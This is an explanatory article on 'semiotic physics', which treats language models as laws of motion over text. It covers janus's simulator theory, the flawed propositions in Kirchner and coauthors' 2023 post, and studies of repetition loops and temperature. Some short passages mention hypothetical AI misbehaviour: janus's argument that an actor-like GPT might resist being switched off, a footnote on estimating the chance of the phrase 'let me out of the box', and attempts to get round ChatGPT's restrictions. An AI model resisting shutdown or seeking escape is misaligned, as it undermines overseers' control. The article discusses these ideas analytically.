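# Semiotic physics: treating language models as laws of motion over text

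## The idea and where it came from

Semiotic physics studies language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as laws of motion for text. In physics, a law of motion determines what can come next from a system's present state. Similarly, a language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to each fragment that could follow it. Jan Hendrik Kirchner (who signs as Jan K), the pseudonymous writer janus and several coauthors proposed the idea on 3 January 2023 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where people discuss AI safety. They hoped that concepts from the mathematics of systems that change over time, such as the attractor (a pattern to which a system returns from many different starting points), would help explain why a model produces the text it does.

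### Text as a moving system

Language models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given some text, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A simple program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and appends it to the text. The program feeds the longer text back into the model and repeats these steps until it is stopped.

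Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the". A model might give "mat" a probability of 30%, "floor" 10% and "roof" 5%, and spread the rest thinly over thousands of other tokens. If the sampler picks "roof", the next step starts from "The cat sat on the roof", and words such as "ladder" and "fire engine" become more likely. Running the loop again from the same five words may produce a different story.

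Developers train a model on single steps of this process. The sentence "The answer is a question", janus's example, yields four exercises: given "The", predict "answer"; given "The answer", predict "is"; and so on. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until it assigns high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. The model receives its own output as input only after training, when someone uses it to generate text, and much of janus's argument depends on this fact.

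A dynamical system is something that changes over time according to a fixed rule. It has a state, which is the information needed to determine how it evolves next, and a rule that leads from each state to the next. The resulting path is called its trajectory. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, the state is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. When this rule is applied repeatedly, some patterns behave like objects. The best known is the glider, a group of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid, even though the rule involves only individual cells and their neighbours.

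The Game of Life is deterministic, whereas text generation involves a random draw at every step, so one starting point can lead to many trajectories. Otherwise the analogy is simple, with the model as the rule and the growing text as the trajectory. It is less obvious what should count as the state, and the team that wrote the 2023 post disagreed about it.

### Simulators and simulacra

The idea behind semiotic physics comes from *Simulators*, an essay janus published in September 2022 while working at Conjecture, an AI safety company. By then, writers on AI safety had spent years sorting possible AI systems into a few types. The Astral Codex Ten post *Janus' Simulators* illustrates these types with global warming. An agent would work to stop it without further human help. A genie, on command, would write and send an angry letter to the coal industry, then wait for its next order. An oracle,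 asked how best to stop global warming, would come up with a plan.

In janus's usage, "GPT" means any transformer that has learned to predict the next token. Such a model fits none of these categories well. It makes a poor oracle because its training rewards likely text, whether true or false, and a model that could only state truths would be bad at continuing fiction. It can follow instructions, but only because some of the text it learned from contains instructions that people follow. The agent category is harder to rule out, since GPT can produce a character who plans and persuades. But it will produce that character's enemy just as readily, and will stop producing both when the scene changes.

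The view that GPT is an agent one level up, an actor whose one desire is to play roles well, adds a hypothesis for which janus had seen no evidence. janus reasoned that if such an actor cared about predicting text correctly, it ought to steer conversations toward text that is easy to predict and resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Training gives GPT no reason to do either, because it never generates passages during training, so the consequences of a passage never affect its score.

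This is a good argument about base models, which are trained only to predict text. It does not fully apply to chatbots, because their developers add further training that often rewards whole responses. Participants in the later seminar knew this and were thinking mainly of base models. They thought that further training might destroy the properties janus described.

In place of the old types, janus proposed the simulator, which is the trained model seen as a rule that can continue any text. A simulacrum is a character, object or process that appears in the text the simulator produces. The simulator relates to a simulacrum as the rules of the Game of Life relate to a glider. A simulacrum may have goals that the simulator need not share.

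janus also uses the comparison with physics to explain why people so often misjudge what a model can do. A student's failed exam doesn't reveal a limit in the laws of physics, even though those laws govern every movement of the student's pen, because another student can pass under the same laws. Likewise, a wrong answer from GPT may show only that the prompt set up a character who would get the answer wrong.

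That parable is persuasive, but janus points out its limit. The answers to a chemistry exam are in the student's brain, not in the laws of physics. In a language model, the knowledge is largely in the rule, because a prompt of a few lines can't hold it. So although a failed prompt is weak evidence of what the model lacks, it still makes sense to ask what the model knows, as it would not for gravity.

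On this view, training a language model is like inferring a physical law from many observed events. A physicist with unlimited observations from every starting condition could count how often each outcome follows, but one with fewer has to find regularities and compress them into a theory. In training, the observations are human writing, and the model that predicts it best has come closest to the rule behind it. One difficulty janus lists is that a page of text omits most of what caused its author to write the next word. Another is that the training data covers only some of the possible conditions, so several different laws could fit it equally well but give different predictions on unfamiliar prompts.

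The distinction spread beyond the forums. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) defines the simulator as the base model together with the sampling loop and a suitable user interface, and says it has no agency of its own, "not even in a degraded sense". *Heads or Tails* (2025) replaces the metaphor with a testable condition: a system simulates something to an observer if the observer's causal model of that thing is a correct simplified description of what goes on in the system. This is stricter than janus's usage, because a language model that writes convincing dialogue for a banker would not count as simulating a banker until someone had written down a causal account of how the banker works and checked that it matches what goes on in the language model.

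### From a seminar to a post

In *Simulators*, janus promised that the next essay would be all about the physics analogy. Instead, a group including janus, Kirchner, Michael Oesterle and a writer who posts as metasemi held a seminar over several months to look for the theory's central themes and open problems, and then published a series of posts. The opening post, on Oesterle's LessWrong profile, lists their shared assumptions. They held that aligning AI, or getting it to do what people intend, is a crucial task, and thought it "more plausible than not" that GPT would be a core component of artificial general intelligence. They hoped eventually to set up simulations that would reliably produce useful alignment research, and believed they needed a theory of simulators first.

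The second post was about semiotic physics. Kirchner and coauthors labelled it "exploratory" and asked people to read the series as a collection of incomplete notes. They disclosed that a language model had written parts of it. A model summarised the transcript of a seminar session, and a model then generated passages from the summaries. People reviewed and edited the result for accuracy but left in many of its oddities. In a comment elsewhere in the series, janus also credited GPT with some of the propositions and proof sketches.

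Readers soon objected that both of the post's mathematical propositions were false as stated. On 21 February Kirchner published a revised version with repaired propositions and a proof of the second, took full responsibility for the errors, and regretted that they had distracted from the broader argument. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) credits Kirchner and colleagues with the idea of treating the simulator as a dynamical system, and develops that idea into a model in which each new token depends on the simulation's complete history.

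The post opens with a puzzle about a joke written by GPT. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, declared that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. GPT produced a "greentext" about the affair, a genre of terse anecdote from the message board 4chan. In it, a lawyer gets a call in the middle of the night from a frantic Google employee, who says that the chatbot wants legal representation. Kirchner and coauthors say they cannot explain why GPT created that exact completion or identify the properties of a text that predict how it will continue, and they do not know how to change those properties to get the outcome they want.

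It is true that the sampling step picked this token from the probabilities and that the training data made this sort of behaviour likely, but Kirchner and coauthors consider such statements descriptions rather than explanations. Similarly, one can correctly say that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, will win this game of Go without explaining how it wins. To explain the greentext, one would have to identify something in the text, perhaps the genre or the opening line, and say how the story would have gone without it.

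### What the analogy claims

Kirchner refers readers who want the conceptual side to a follow-up note by metasemi, which is clearer than the post about where the analogy stops. Metasemi considers it accurate but incomplete to say that GPT predicts the next token, because the interesting behaviour appears only when the model runs in a loop for hundreds or thousands of steps and the growing text carries information from each step to the next.

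Tokens are the elementary particles of this "physics". Just as real physics gives rise to stars and snails, the rule that governs tokens gives rise to stories and the characters in them. Each time a token is drawn, the text could continue in different ways, so the text that someone reads is one branch among all those the model could have produced. metasemi compares this to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch. The practical advice that follows is to study models as naturalists would, by generating a lot of text and watching what happens, as well as studying their internal structure.

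The forks make the first of the three questions harder to answer, because every draw adds a little information that neither the prompt nor the model had settled. Kirchner and coauthors concede in a footnote that sometimes there may be no better answer to why a model generated something "than that it was possible". A successful theory might therefore explain why a story about a lawyer was a likely continuation, but not why this particular run took the less likely of two turns, since only the draw decided that.

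metasemi argues that, despite the analogy with physics, language models do not come to resemble the physical world more closely as they improve. GPT will continue a scene in which Harry Potter casts a spell as readily as one in which an engineer designs a bridge, and it should, because people write both. The same would be true of a future model that predicted text perfectly by simulating whole human beings, down to their cognitive processes. Suppose a huge collection of writings came either from such a model or from a person, with no way to tell which. If a person wrote them, the useful explanation would be in terms of what the words mean, even though physics governs the writer's brain. The same explanation would work for the model, so semiotic physics would have converged with human semantics. This assumes that something like human meaning operates inside the model. metasemi believes it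 does, but does not argue for it in the note, and invites sceptics to treat it as a hypothesis to test.

The largest difference from real physics is that a language model has far fewer possible states but a much more complicated law of motion. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and can take in at most 1,024 at once, which allows 50,257^1,024, or about 10^4,814, different full-length texts. If one describes the universe by the position and velocity of every atom, as Kirchner and coauthors do for the comparison, and takes the usual estimate of 10^80 atoms, the number of possible arrangements is a power of ten whose exponent is about eighty digits long. The Schrödinger equation, the basic law of motion in quantum mechanics, fits on one line, while the rule in the largest version of GPT-2 consists of about 1.5 billion learned numbers.

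metasemi infers that nobody should expect a one-line law for language models. A commenter on the post drew a less comfortable conclusion. Physicists run simple rules forward because the complicated behaviour appears only in the running. If the complication is already inside the rule, it may be better to open up the model than to watch the trajectories it produces. The commenter allowed that the balance could shift once models did more of their reasoning in generated text, over many steps, and less of it within a single one.

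### The dispute over the name

Both halves of the name drew objections. ejb, a doctoral student in computational cognitive science, asked why the subject was not simply called computational linguistics. "Semiotics" might seem to suit models that handle program code, mathematics and emojis as well as natural language, but a text model receives all of these as tokens, and semiotics, the general study of signs, covers much more. Charles Sanders Peirce, one of its founders, distinguished symbols, which have meaning by convention, from icons, which resemble what they stand for, and indexes, which have a real connection to it, as smoke has to fire. ejb pointed out that no analysis in the series used this distinction or any other specific to semiotics rather than linguistics. The word "physics" seemed unnecessary too, since researchers had long studied the dynamics of language under the name of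 computational modelling, with no apparent disadvantage. Another commenter preferred to call the field the complex dynamics of transformers, since that is where the mathematics comes from.

metasemi replied with what metasemi called a perhaps naive "answer/evasion". Semiotic physics works at a lower level than linguistics, closer to the study of firing neurons than to the study of grammar. metasemi admitted that this defends "physics" and hardly justifies "semiotic", and could add only that the particles in question are particles of language. ejb was not convinced about the level, because most such work describes patterns in a model's output and ignores the machinery underneath, much as linguists do. Oddly, ejb ended up with more sympathy for the other half of the name: models that process images as well as text, such as GPT-4, begin to blur the line between symbol and icon.

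Judging by the post as it stands, ejb has the stronger argument about the word "semiotic", because the mathematics would be the same without any reference to semiotics. Kirchner mentions Ferdinand de Saussure, the other founder of the field, only once, in a footnote, as a possible origin of the distinction between an expression and its meaning. *Language Models as Semiotic Machines* (2024) actually uses the tradition. It takes Saussure's division of the sign into a signifier, such as a spoken sound, and a signified, the concept that goes with it. It then matches the signifier to the token and the signified to the token's embedding, which is its position in the many-dimensional space where the model represents tokens.

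## The formal definitions and the two propositions

The mathematics of semiotic physics starts from an alphabet, T, the finite set of tokens a model can use. Kirchner calls any sequence of these tokens, including the empty sequence, a trajectory. If each word in the post's phrase "cat and a dog" is one token, then "cat" is a trajectory of one token and "cat and a" is a trajectory of three.

The transition rule, θ, takes a trajectory and returns a probability for every token in the alphabet. Given "cat and a", it might return 0.4 for "dog" and 0.1 for "mouse". Kirchner describes θ as a random function, which is misleading, because a trained model returns the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text. The randomness comes from the sampling procedure, φ, which picks one token from those with a probability above zero. The evolution operator, ψ, applies the transition rule, samples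 a token and appends it to the trajectory. Applying ψ once to "cat and a" or three times to "cat" may give "cat and a dog".

The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Suppose that the model opens a text with "cat" one time in a thousand, and then gives "and" a probability of 0.1, "a" 0.05 and "dog" 0.4. The probability of "cat and a dog" is

0.001 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.000002,

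or two in a million. This assumes that the program draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. The definition of φ also allows greedy sampling, which always takes the most likely token. A greedy program produces one continuation with certainty, so the product no longer describes what it does.

Kirchner's definitions cap the length of a trajectory at the model's context length, which is 1,024 tokens for GPT-2. But both propositions are about sequences that grow without limit, which the cap rules out. The simplest fix is to let the text grow without limit while the transition rule depends only on the most recent 1,024 tokens.

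### Token or context as the state

Kirchner identifies the state of the system with a single token. Several readers thought this was wrong, as Oesterle and metasemi had before the post went up. The state of a dynamical system should determine what can happen next, and the last token of a text isn't enough to do that. What follows "a" in "cat and a" differs from what follows it in "once upon a". A mathematician in the comments gave the example of writing out the digits of pi (3, 1, 4, 1, 5). The first 1 is followed by a 4 and the second by a 5, so one has to know the earlier digits as well. (The same commenter also objected that a text shows only part of the situation it describes, which is a problem about meaning.) The critics take the state to be the whole context, so a trajectory is a list of contexts, each one token longer than the last.

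Kirchner replied that treating tokens as states makes the mathematics cleaner and has a precedent in physics. In a first-order system, the present position x determines how x changes. In a higher-order system, the motion also depends on the direction from which the system arrived at x, but Kirchner would still call x the state. A language model would be a system of very high order, in which the next token depends on the present token and the tokens before it.

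The precedent from physics supports the critics. A photograph of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling, so physicists normally include velocity in the state of a moving body. This turns a second-order system into a first-order one with a larger state. Including the earlier tokens in the state does the same for a language model. The post does this too when it compares GPT-2 with the universe. It includes velocity in the state of each atom, and it counts GPT-2's 10^4,814 "possible states" as whole contexts rather than the 50,257 individual tokens.

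In *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, from March 2023, Cleo Nardo added a point that both sides had overlooked. Once the context window is full, each step adds a new token to the end and drops the oldest token from the beginning. Nardo calls a full window a page-state. GPT-3, with a window of 2,048 tokens, has about 10^9,628 page-states. Each leads directly to at most 50,257 others, and after 2,048 steps none of the original tokens is left. This makes generation a finite-state Markov chain, a random process with finitely many states in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current one.

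The deletion changes what the system can do. Suppose that the window holds 2,048 zeros and the model produces another. The text on the screen gets longer, but the model receives exactly the same input as before, so it can't do anything special on reaching the 5,000th zero. If generation only added tokens, the input would be different at every step.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, also defines generation as a Markov chain on whole contexts, but lets the context grow. Each new state is the old context plus one token, so the system never returns to an earlier state. When a model repeats "the dog and the dog and", only its recent tokens repeat, and Farid accepts that the terms "loop" and "attractor" can only describe those tokens, not the full state. Farid's definition applies while the context window is filling up and Nardo's applies once it is full,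 so the two are compatible.

So the critics are right about the word "state". The two propositions have other problems, but this mistake does them little harm, because Kirchner's transition rule takes the whole trajectory as its input anyway.

### Proposition 1: long sequences become unlikely

A token bridge is a sequence that starts at one chosen token and ends at another. For example, "cat and a dog" is a bridge from "cat" to "dog". According to the January version of Proposition 1, the probability of any given bridge between two fixed tokens falls steadily as the bridge gets longer, and tends to zero.

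A commenter named Erik found a counterexample to the first half of the claim. Almost any sensible model will give a higher probability to the full count from 1 to 10 than to the shorter sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10. Suppose that after 7, a model gives 10 a probability of 0.001, but gives the correct next number a probability of 0.95 at each step. Continuing through 8 and 9 to 10 then has probability 0.95³, or about 0.86, compared with 0.001 for jumping straight to 10. Adding tokens to the middle of a bridge changes the context before the last token, which can make that token far more likely.

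Kirchner agreed that this disproved the claim, and the revised proposition covers only tokens added at the end. Each added token multiplies the probability by a factor of at most 1, so the probability cannot rise.

The second half of the claim, that the probability tends to zero, had a separate fault. It is tempting to think that if one keeps multiplying by numbers below 1, the result must shrink to nothing. It need not. Take the factors 1 − 1/n², starting from n = 2:

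3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × 24/25 × …

The product of the factors up to n = N is (N + 1)/(2N). This is 3/4 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, and 0.505 by N = 100. Its limit is 1/2, because the factors approach 1 too quickly for the product to approach 0. A model could behave this way if it got stuck on a token and its chance of escaping after n repetitions were 1/n². It would have some chance of escape at every step, yet an even chance of repeating the token forever. Erik and at least two other readers raised this objection, one of them complaining a month after publication that the error was still there.

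The February revision deals with this by defining "non-degenerate", which the version Erik read had used without explanation. A model is non-degenerate if there is some fixed number ε above zero such that no token ever gets a probability higher than 1 − ε. Kirchner requires this for "almost all" sequences, but a commenter pointed out that the phrase has no clear meaning on a finite set, and it is simpler to require it for all of them. A sequence of B tokens then has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^B, which tends to zero as B grows, so the corrected proof is sound. If ε is 0.01, no particular sequence of 1,000 tokens can have a probability above about 1 in 23,000.

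It is less clear that real models meet the condition. Kirchner concedes that a model in a very strong repetition loop might not, though a footnote adds that even fairly weak models give some probability to breaking out. As the 1/n² example shows, that isn't enough, because the probability has to stay above a fixed positive number however long the loop has lasted.

Nardo's deletion step supplies that floor. A language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which in exact arithmetic never gives a token a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If the model reads only a fixed number of recent tokens, it can receive only finitely many contexts, so there is a smallest probability, δ, that any token gets in any of them. Every other token has a probability of at least δ, so no token can have one above 1 − δ. A commenter on Proposition 1 had guessed that it relied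 on an assumption like this.

This argument fails for a context that keeps growing, so one has to measure. Farid tracked repetition loops in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open models, and found that the gap between the scores of the repeated token and its best competitor widens at first and then levels off, which is what the non-degenerate condition requires. The condition can still fail in practice, because rounding can turn a probability very close to 1 into exactly 1, and many programs discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which may leave only one to choose from.

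Proposition 1 is weak even where it holds. It applies equally to a fair coin, and ε may be so small that the limit is irrelevant to any text anyone will generate. A loop with a one-in-a-million chance of ending at each step has a 99.9% chance of lasting 1,000 steps.

### Proposition 2: the likeliest path

The second proposition is more ambitious. It concerns the total probability of getting from one token to another, summed over every bridge, or sequence of a given length that connects them. Four-token bridges from "cat" to "dog" include "cat and a dog", "cat with a dog" and "cat versus a dog". GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion of these, most of them nonsense. The number grows exponentially with length, so nobody can compute the sum for long bridges. Kirchner suggested that this might not be necessary, because the most likely bridge would determine the total.

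Kirchner defines the average action, J, of a sequence as the negative natural logarithm of its probability, divided by its length in tokens. The sequence "cat and a dog" has probability 0.000002, whose natural logarithm is about −13.12, so its average action over four tokens is about 3.28. (Kirchner counts steps and calls this a bridge of length 3, but the formulas count tokens; the difference is negligible for long bridges.) A sequence of B tokens with average action J has probability e^(−BJ), so the most likely sequence of a given length is the one with the lowest average action. The name comes from physics, where the path an object takes can often be found by minimising a quantity called the action.

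The revised Proposition 2 says that as B grows,

(1/B) × ln(total probability of all bridges) → −(lowest average action of any bridge).

For long bridges, the total probability would then be roughly e^(−BJ*), where J* is the lowest average action. Kirchner calls this a large deviation principle, after a branch of probability theory that studies how quickly rare events become rarer.

The proof starts by factoring the likeliest bridge's probability, e^(−BJ*), out of the total probability. This leaves a bracket containing 1 plus a term e^(−B(J − J*)) for every other bridge. Kirchner argues that, because J is larger than J* for all the others, these terms shrink rapidly to zero and the bracket tends to 1, leaving only the likeliest bridge's probability.

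We can test this with a fair coin. Let the alphabet be 0 and 1, each with probability 1/2 at every step, and consider all sequences of B flips that start with 0 and end with 1. Each sequence has probability 1/2^B, so its average action is ln 2, or about 0.693. According to the proposition, the logarithm of the total probability, divided by B, should approach −0.693. But the total probability is the chance that the first flip is 0 and the last is 1, which is 1/4 for any B of at least 2, so the logarithm divided by B approaches 0.

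| Length B | Number of bridges | Probability of each | Total probability | ln(total)/B | Value according to Proposition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 | 1/1,024 | 1/4 | −0.139 | −0.693 |
| 100 | 3.2 × 10^29 | 7.9 × 10^−31 | 1/4 | −0.014 | −0.693 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10^300 | 9.3 × 10^−302 | 1/4 | −0.001 | −0.693 |

The left side of the proposition tends to 0 while the right side stays at −0.693, so the revised proposition is also false. At 100 flips, the approximation e^(−BJ*) gives a probability of about 8 × 10^−31 for an event that happens a quarter of the time.

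This goes wrong because the number of terms in the bracket grows exponentially. Each extra flip halves the probability of any one bridge but doubles the number of bridges, so the two effects cancel.

The proof assumes a single most likely bridge, while all the fair coin's bridges tie. The proposition still fails for a biased coin, which has no such tie. If 0 comes up with probability 0.6, the most likely sequence from 0 to 0 is all zeros and has an average action of 0.511, but the total probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 at every length. The individual terms in the bracket don't all shrink to zero either. A sequence that differs from the most likely one in a single flip has 0.4 in place of one factor of 0.6, so its term is 2/3 at any length.

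Language models have the same problem. Suppose "the" makes up about 5% of the tokens in a model's output. The chance that the next token is "the" should still be about 5% a thousand or ten thousand tokens after the word "This". The total probability of such a bridge levels off, so its logarithm divided by B tends to 0. But in a non-degenerate model, the average action of every sequence is at least −ln(1 − ε), which is above 0. The two sides therefore cannot agree for any end token whose probability doesn't shrink exponentially with distance.

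For a model with a fixed window and ordinary softmax sampling, this rules out every possible end token, because each has a probability of at least δ at every step. Proposition 2 is therefore false under the same lower bound that makes Proposition 1 true.

Readers of the January version had come close to this. That version was less clear because its proof read "Left to the reader as an exercise", a joke for which Kirchner later apologised. One commenter noted that the most likely path gives only a lower bound on the total probability, and suggested looking at bridges from "the" to "the" with a thousand tokens between them. Erik expected the chance of reaching a distant token to settle at that token's ordinary frequency. Kirchner defended the proposition, replying that at a great distance all the bridges would be about equally likely and only the prior likelihood of the end token would matter.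 That is plausible, but it means that the total probability levels off, which contradicts the revised proposition.

### When one path does dominate

Proposition 2 needs an extra term. Let M be the total probability divided by the probability of the likeliest path, which can be read as the effective number of paths. Then, exactly and at every length,

(1/B) × ln(total probability) = −J* + (1/B) × ln M.

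Kirchner's version holds when the last term tends to 0, that is, when M grows more slowly than exponentially. This happens if the event leaves little freedom along the way. Only B sequences of B fair coin flips contain exactly one head, for example, and ln(B)/B does tend to 0, so the likeliest path gives the right rate. It also happens if a loop is so sticky that repeating forever keeps a probability above zero, although then both sides are 0 and the formula says nothing useful. (OpenAI's ada model, on which Kirchner tried the formula, falls readily into loops when restricted to coin flips, so a rough match there is weak support.)

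A single path can also dominate at a fixed length as the randomness of the sampling approaches zero. The number of paths then stays the same while the gaps between their probabilities widen. This is closer to the usual situation in physics, where an improbable event under weak noise nearly always happens in the least improbable way. Kirchner instead keeps the noise fixed and makes the path longer, so the number of paths also grows and can offset the gaps between their probabilities.

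Standard large deviation theory accounts for the number of sequences. The chance that at least 80% of B fair flips come up heads falls roughly as e^(−0.193B). The rate 0.193 is the average action per flip of each sequence, 0.693, minus the exponential growth rate of the number of sequences with 80% heads, 0.500. A corrected Proposition 2 would likewise have to use the best trade-off between how likely each path is and how many similar paths there are.

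The correction would undo much of the simplification Kirchner wanted, because it brings back the hopeless counting problem that the proposition had replaced with a search for one best path. Kirchner did warn that the search might be no easier, since in the worst case one would have to list every bridge. The error also matters for a use Kirchner suggests in a footnote, where the bridge might end in something one particularly cares about, such as the words "let me out of the box". If someone used only the likeliest route to estimate the chance of that phrase appearing a thousand tokens into a conversation, the estimate would be close to zero even if the model produced the phrase quite often.

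## Measurements of loops, attractors and chaos in generated text

The 2023 post contains one experiment, in which a language model simulated coin flips. Kirchner and coauthors used ada, a small model in OpenAI's GPT-3 series. They set the probability of every token except 0 (tails) and 1 (heads) to zero and sampled strings of the two digits. The strings ended in 0 much more often than in 1, and the chance of each result depended on the earlier flips. After ada produced the same digit four or five times in a row, it gave that digit a probability close to 100% and kept repeating it.

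A hypothetical coin shows how much this matters. Its first flip is fair, but each later flip repeats the previous result with probability 0.95. The probability of twenty heads in a row is then 0.5 × 0.95^19, or about 0.19, compared with about one in a million for a fair coin. The hypothetical coin is simpler than ada, because its chance of repeating is the same however long the run, while ada's rose over the first few repeats.

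Restricting the model to two tokens may explain part of the effect. After writing five zeros, a model might normally end the list or start a new sentence, but here it could only write another digit.

### Other models as coins

Later models often make the opposite mistake. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked six chat models to flip 20 coins. Most switched between heads and tails too often and avoided long runs, as people do when they make up a random sequence. People switch about 60% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3 switched about 65% when it wrote its results as letters separated by spaces. At that rate, if each flip depended only on the one before, 20 heads in a row would come up about once in a billion attempts.

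But when Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked for the letters in one unbroken string, Llama 3 switched only 38% of the time, so it repeated letters more often than a fair coin would. The tendency to switch doesn't seem to be copied from the training data either. In six large collections of text, an H in such sequences was followed by another H between 62% and 81% of the time.

In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) found behaviour closer to ada's. They told several OpenAI models how often a coin should land tails and asked for a series of flips. GPT-4 followed the requested frequency well. Two versions of ChatGPT did so only for coins that favoured heads. When the coin was supposed to favour tails, most of their sequences ended up repeating "Tails".

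In another test, Bigelow and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 a repeating pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, and varied its length. The model's predictions still looked random after a short stretch of the pattern, but after a longer one they switched abruptly to continuing it almost with certainty. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as a choice between two hypotheses, a random process and a simple rule, in which the rule is chosen once there is enough evidence for it. This would also explain ada's locking, since a long row of zeros is better evidence for "all zeros" than for coin flips.

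Kirchner says in a footnote that the same principle applies to models other than ada. Flips in other models do depend on earlier flips, but whether a model repeats itself or alternates varies with the model and even with the spacing of the letters.

### From tokens to meaning

Comparing position by position works for strings of digits but badly for prose, because "The film was great" and "I loved that movie" have no words in common, while "He is guilty" and "He is not guilty" differ by only one. Kirchner and coauthors therefore add two functions to their formalism, one that maps a text to a point in a space of meanings and one that measures the distance between two such points. For the first, they suggest a standard sentence-embedding program, which turns passages with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They concede that this may be circular, presumably because such a program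 is itself a neural network trained on text.

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, then describes how quickly two texts drift apart in meaning. If they start a small distance d apart, their distance after n tokens is roughly

d × e^(λn).

If λ is 0.1, the distance grows about 150-fold over 50 tokens, and if λ is −0.1, it shrinks by the same factor. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, roughly measures how long the two texts stay related, and is ten tokens when λ is 0.1. According to the post, the exponent is very low for the opening of a Shakespeare poem, higher for "Good evening, this is the 9 o'clock", and higher still for a story whose prompt includes a random-looking seed.

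Kirchner and coauthors use these ideas to define three kinds of sequence.

| Term | Meaning | Examples from the post |
|---|---|---|
| Attractor sequence | Small changes to the starting text make little difference to the continuation (negative exponent) | Rewording an instruction; ChatGPT answering attempts to get round its restrictions with "I am a language model trained by OpenAI"; stories stuck at a wedding party |
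| Chaotic sequence | Small changes to the starting text can lead to a drastically different continuation (positive exponent) | Prophecies; stories generated from a random seed |
| Absorbing sequence | The text cannot easily get out of it | A prompt that repeats one token many times; ada's coin flips |

The formal definition of a chaotic sequence is the same as that of an attractor sequence, except that the exponent is positive. A commenter objected that this applies the label to the wrong part of the text. An attractor is where texts end up, so that label fits the last part of a text. Chaos should be found near the start, before the possible continuations separate, because any particular ending is only one of many. The commenter would call a sequence chaotic when its exponent is high. This seems right, since a story that grew from a random seed may well end in ordinary prose.

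There are two further problems with measuring the exponent. Two runs from the same prompt usually separate, but their initial distance is zero, and zero multiplied by any growth factor is still zero, so the formula can't describe the separation. One has to switch off the randomness or compare many runs, as Kirchner suggests in a footnote. The exponent is also meant for very small changes, but the smallest possible change to a text is a whole token.

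### Getting out of a repetition loop

Absorbing sequences are the easiest of the three kinds to measure, because recognising an exact repetition doesn't require interpreting the text. Farid studied how models leave such loops. The sampling program divides the model's scores by a number called the temperature, T, before softmax turns them into probabilities. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, so the program picks the most likely token more often.

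Suppose that the token that continues the loop has only one competitor, whose score is lower by Δ. The chance of leaving the loop at this step is

1 / (1 + e^(Δ/T)).

With a gap of 5, the chance of leaving the loop at each token is about 0.7% at temperature 1 and 0.005% at temperature 0.5. If the gap stayed the same, the text would remain in the loop for an average of about 150 tokens at temperature 1 and about 22,000 at temperature 0.5.

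At low temperatures this is the Arrhenius law from chemistry, which describes how the rate of a reaction depends on temperature and the height of an energy barrier. Farid points out that the law follows almost directly from softmax. The measured escape rates fit it very closely, but this mostly confirms the arithmetic. The measurements of the gap, which widens during a loop and then levels off, are more informative.

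Farid ran GPT-2 and a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on 40 prompts, always taking the likeliest token. Within 320 tokens, 37 of each model's 40 runs had ended in a loop, typically 22 or 23 tokens long. In GPT-2, the median of the smallest gap in each cycle rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth, with a usual ceiling of around 4. Each repetition thus made the next one more likely, much as with ada's zeros.

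Because of this ceiling, the loops are not strictly absorbing, and whether one counts as a trap depends on how long the program runs. GPT-2 had an even chance of leaving a loop within a single cycle at a temperature of about 0.67, and within 1,024 cycles at 0.40. Larger models had deeper traps, with the typical gap at which the loops levelled off rising from 3.0 to 4.8 across four Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. It is unclear whether this trend continues in the much larger models used today.

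Raising the temperature gets rid of loops but eventually produces nonsense. Farid counted a text as coherent if it was no more repetitive than the 95th percentile of human-written passages and no harder for a second model to predict than the 90th percentile. At temperature 0.8, 82% of GPT-2's texts met both limits, but fewer than a quarter did at 0.6 or 0.9. For two of the 40 prompts, no temperature tried gave coherent text. Farid notes that a text could meet both limits without making sense, because they measure only repetition and surprise.

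Farid found a similar band in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering. On 18 school maths problems, it reached the answer in 28% of cases at temperature 0.2, 61% at 0.6 and 22% at 1.0. Eighteen problems are too few to locate the band precisely. In the failures at low temperature, the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words until it had used up its 1,024 tokens, but it never fell into an exact loop. A search for repeated tokens would miss this kind of repetition, so the post's proposal to measure distances between meanings could be useful here.

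If loops behave so predictably, one might hope to control them. Farid built three controllers for GPT-2:

- The first raised the temperature whenever it detected a loop. At a starting temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of texts that ended in loops from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive.
- The second deleted the text back to the start of the loop and sampled again. At temperature 0.5 it removed every exact loop, and 91% of the texts were still repetitive.
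- The third continually adjusted the temperature in response to repetition and surprise. Between 21% and 83% of its texts were coherent, depending on the settings, so at best it matched the 82% that a fixed temperature of 0.8 had achieved.

Farid's explanation is that the controllers change the amount of randomness, while the trap is in the text the model has already written and rereads at each step. A better controller might edit the stored record of that text or directly alter the model's internal activity. The theory of loops explained well when a text escapes, but using it to control generation did not produce better text than trying several temperatures and keeping the best one. This is discouraging for semiotic physics, which aims to use such concepts to steer models.

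### Paraphrases that go round in circles

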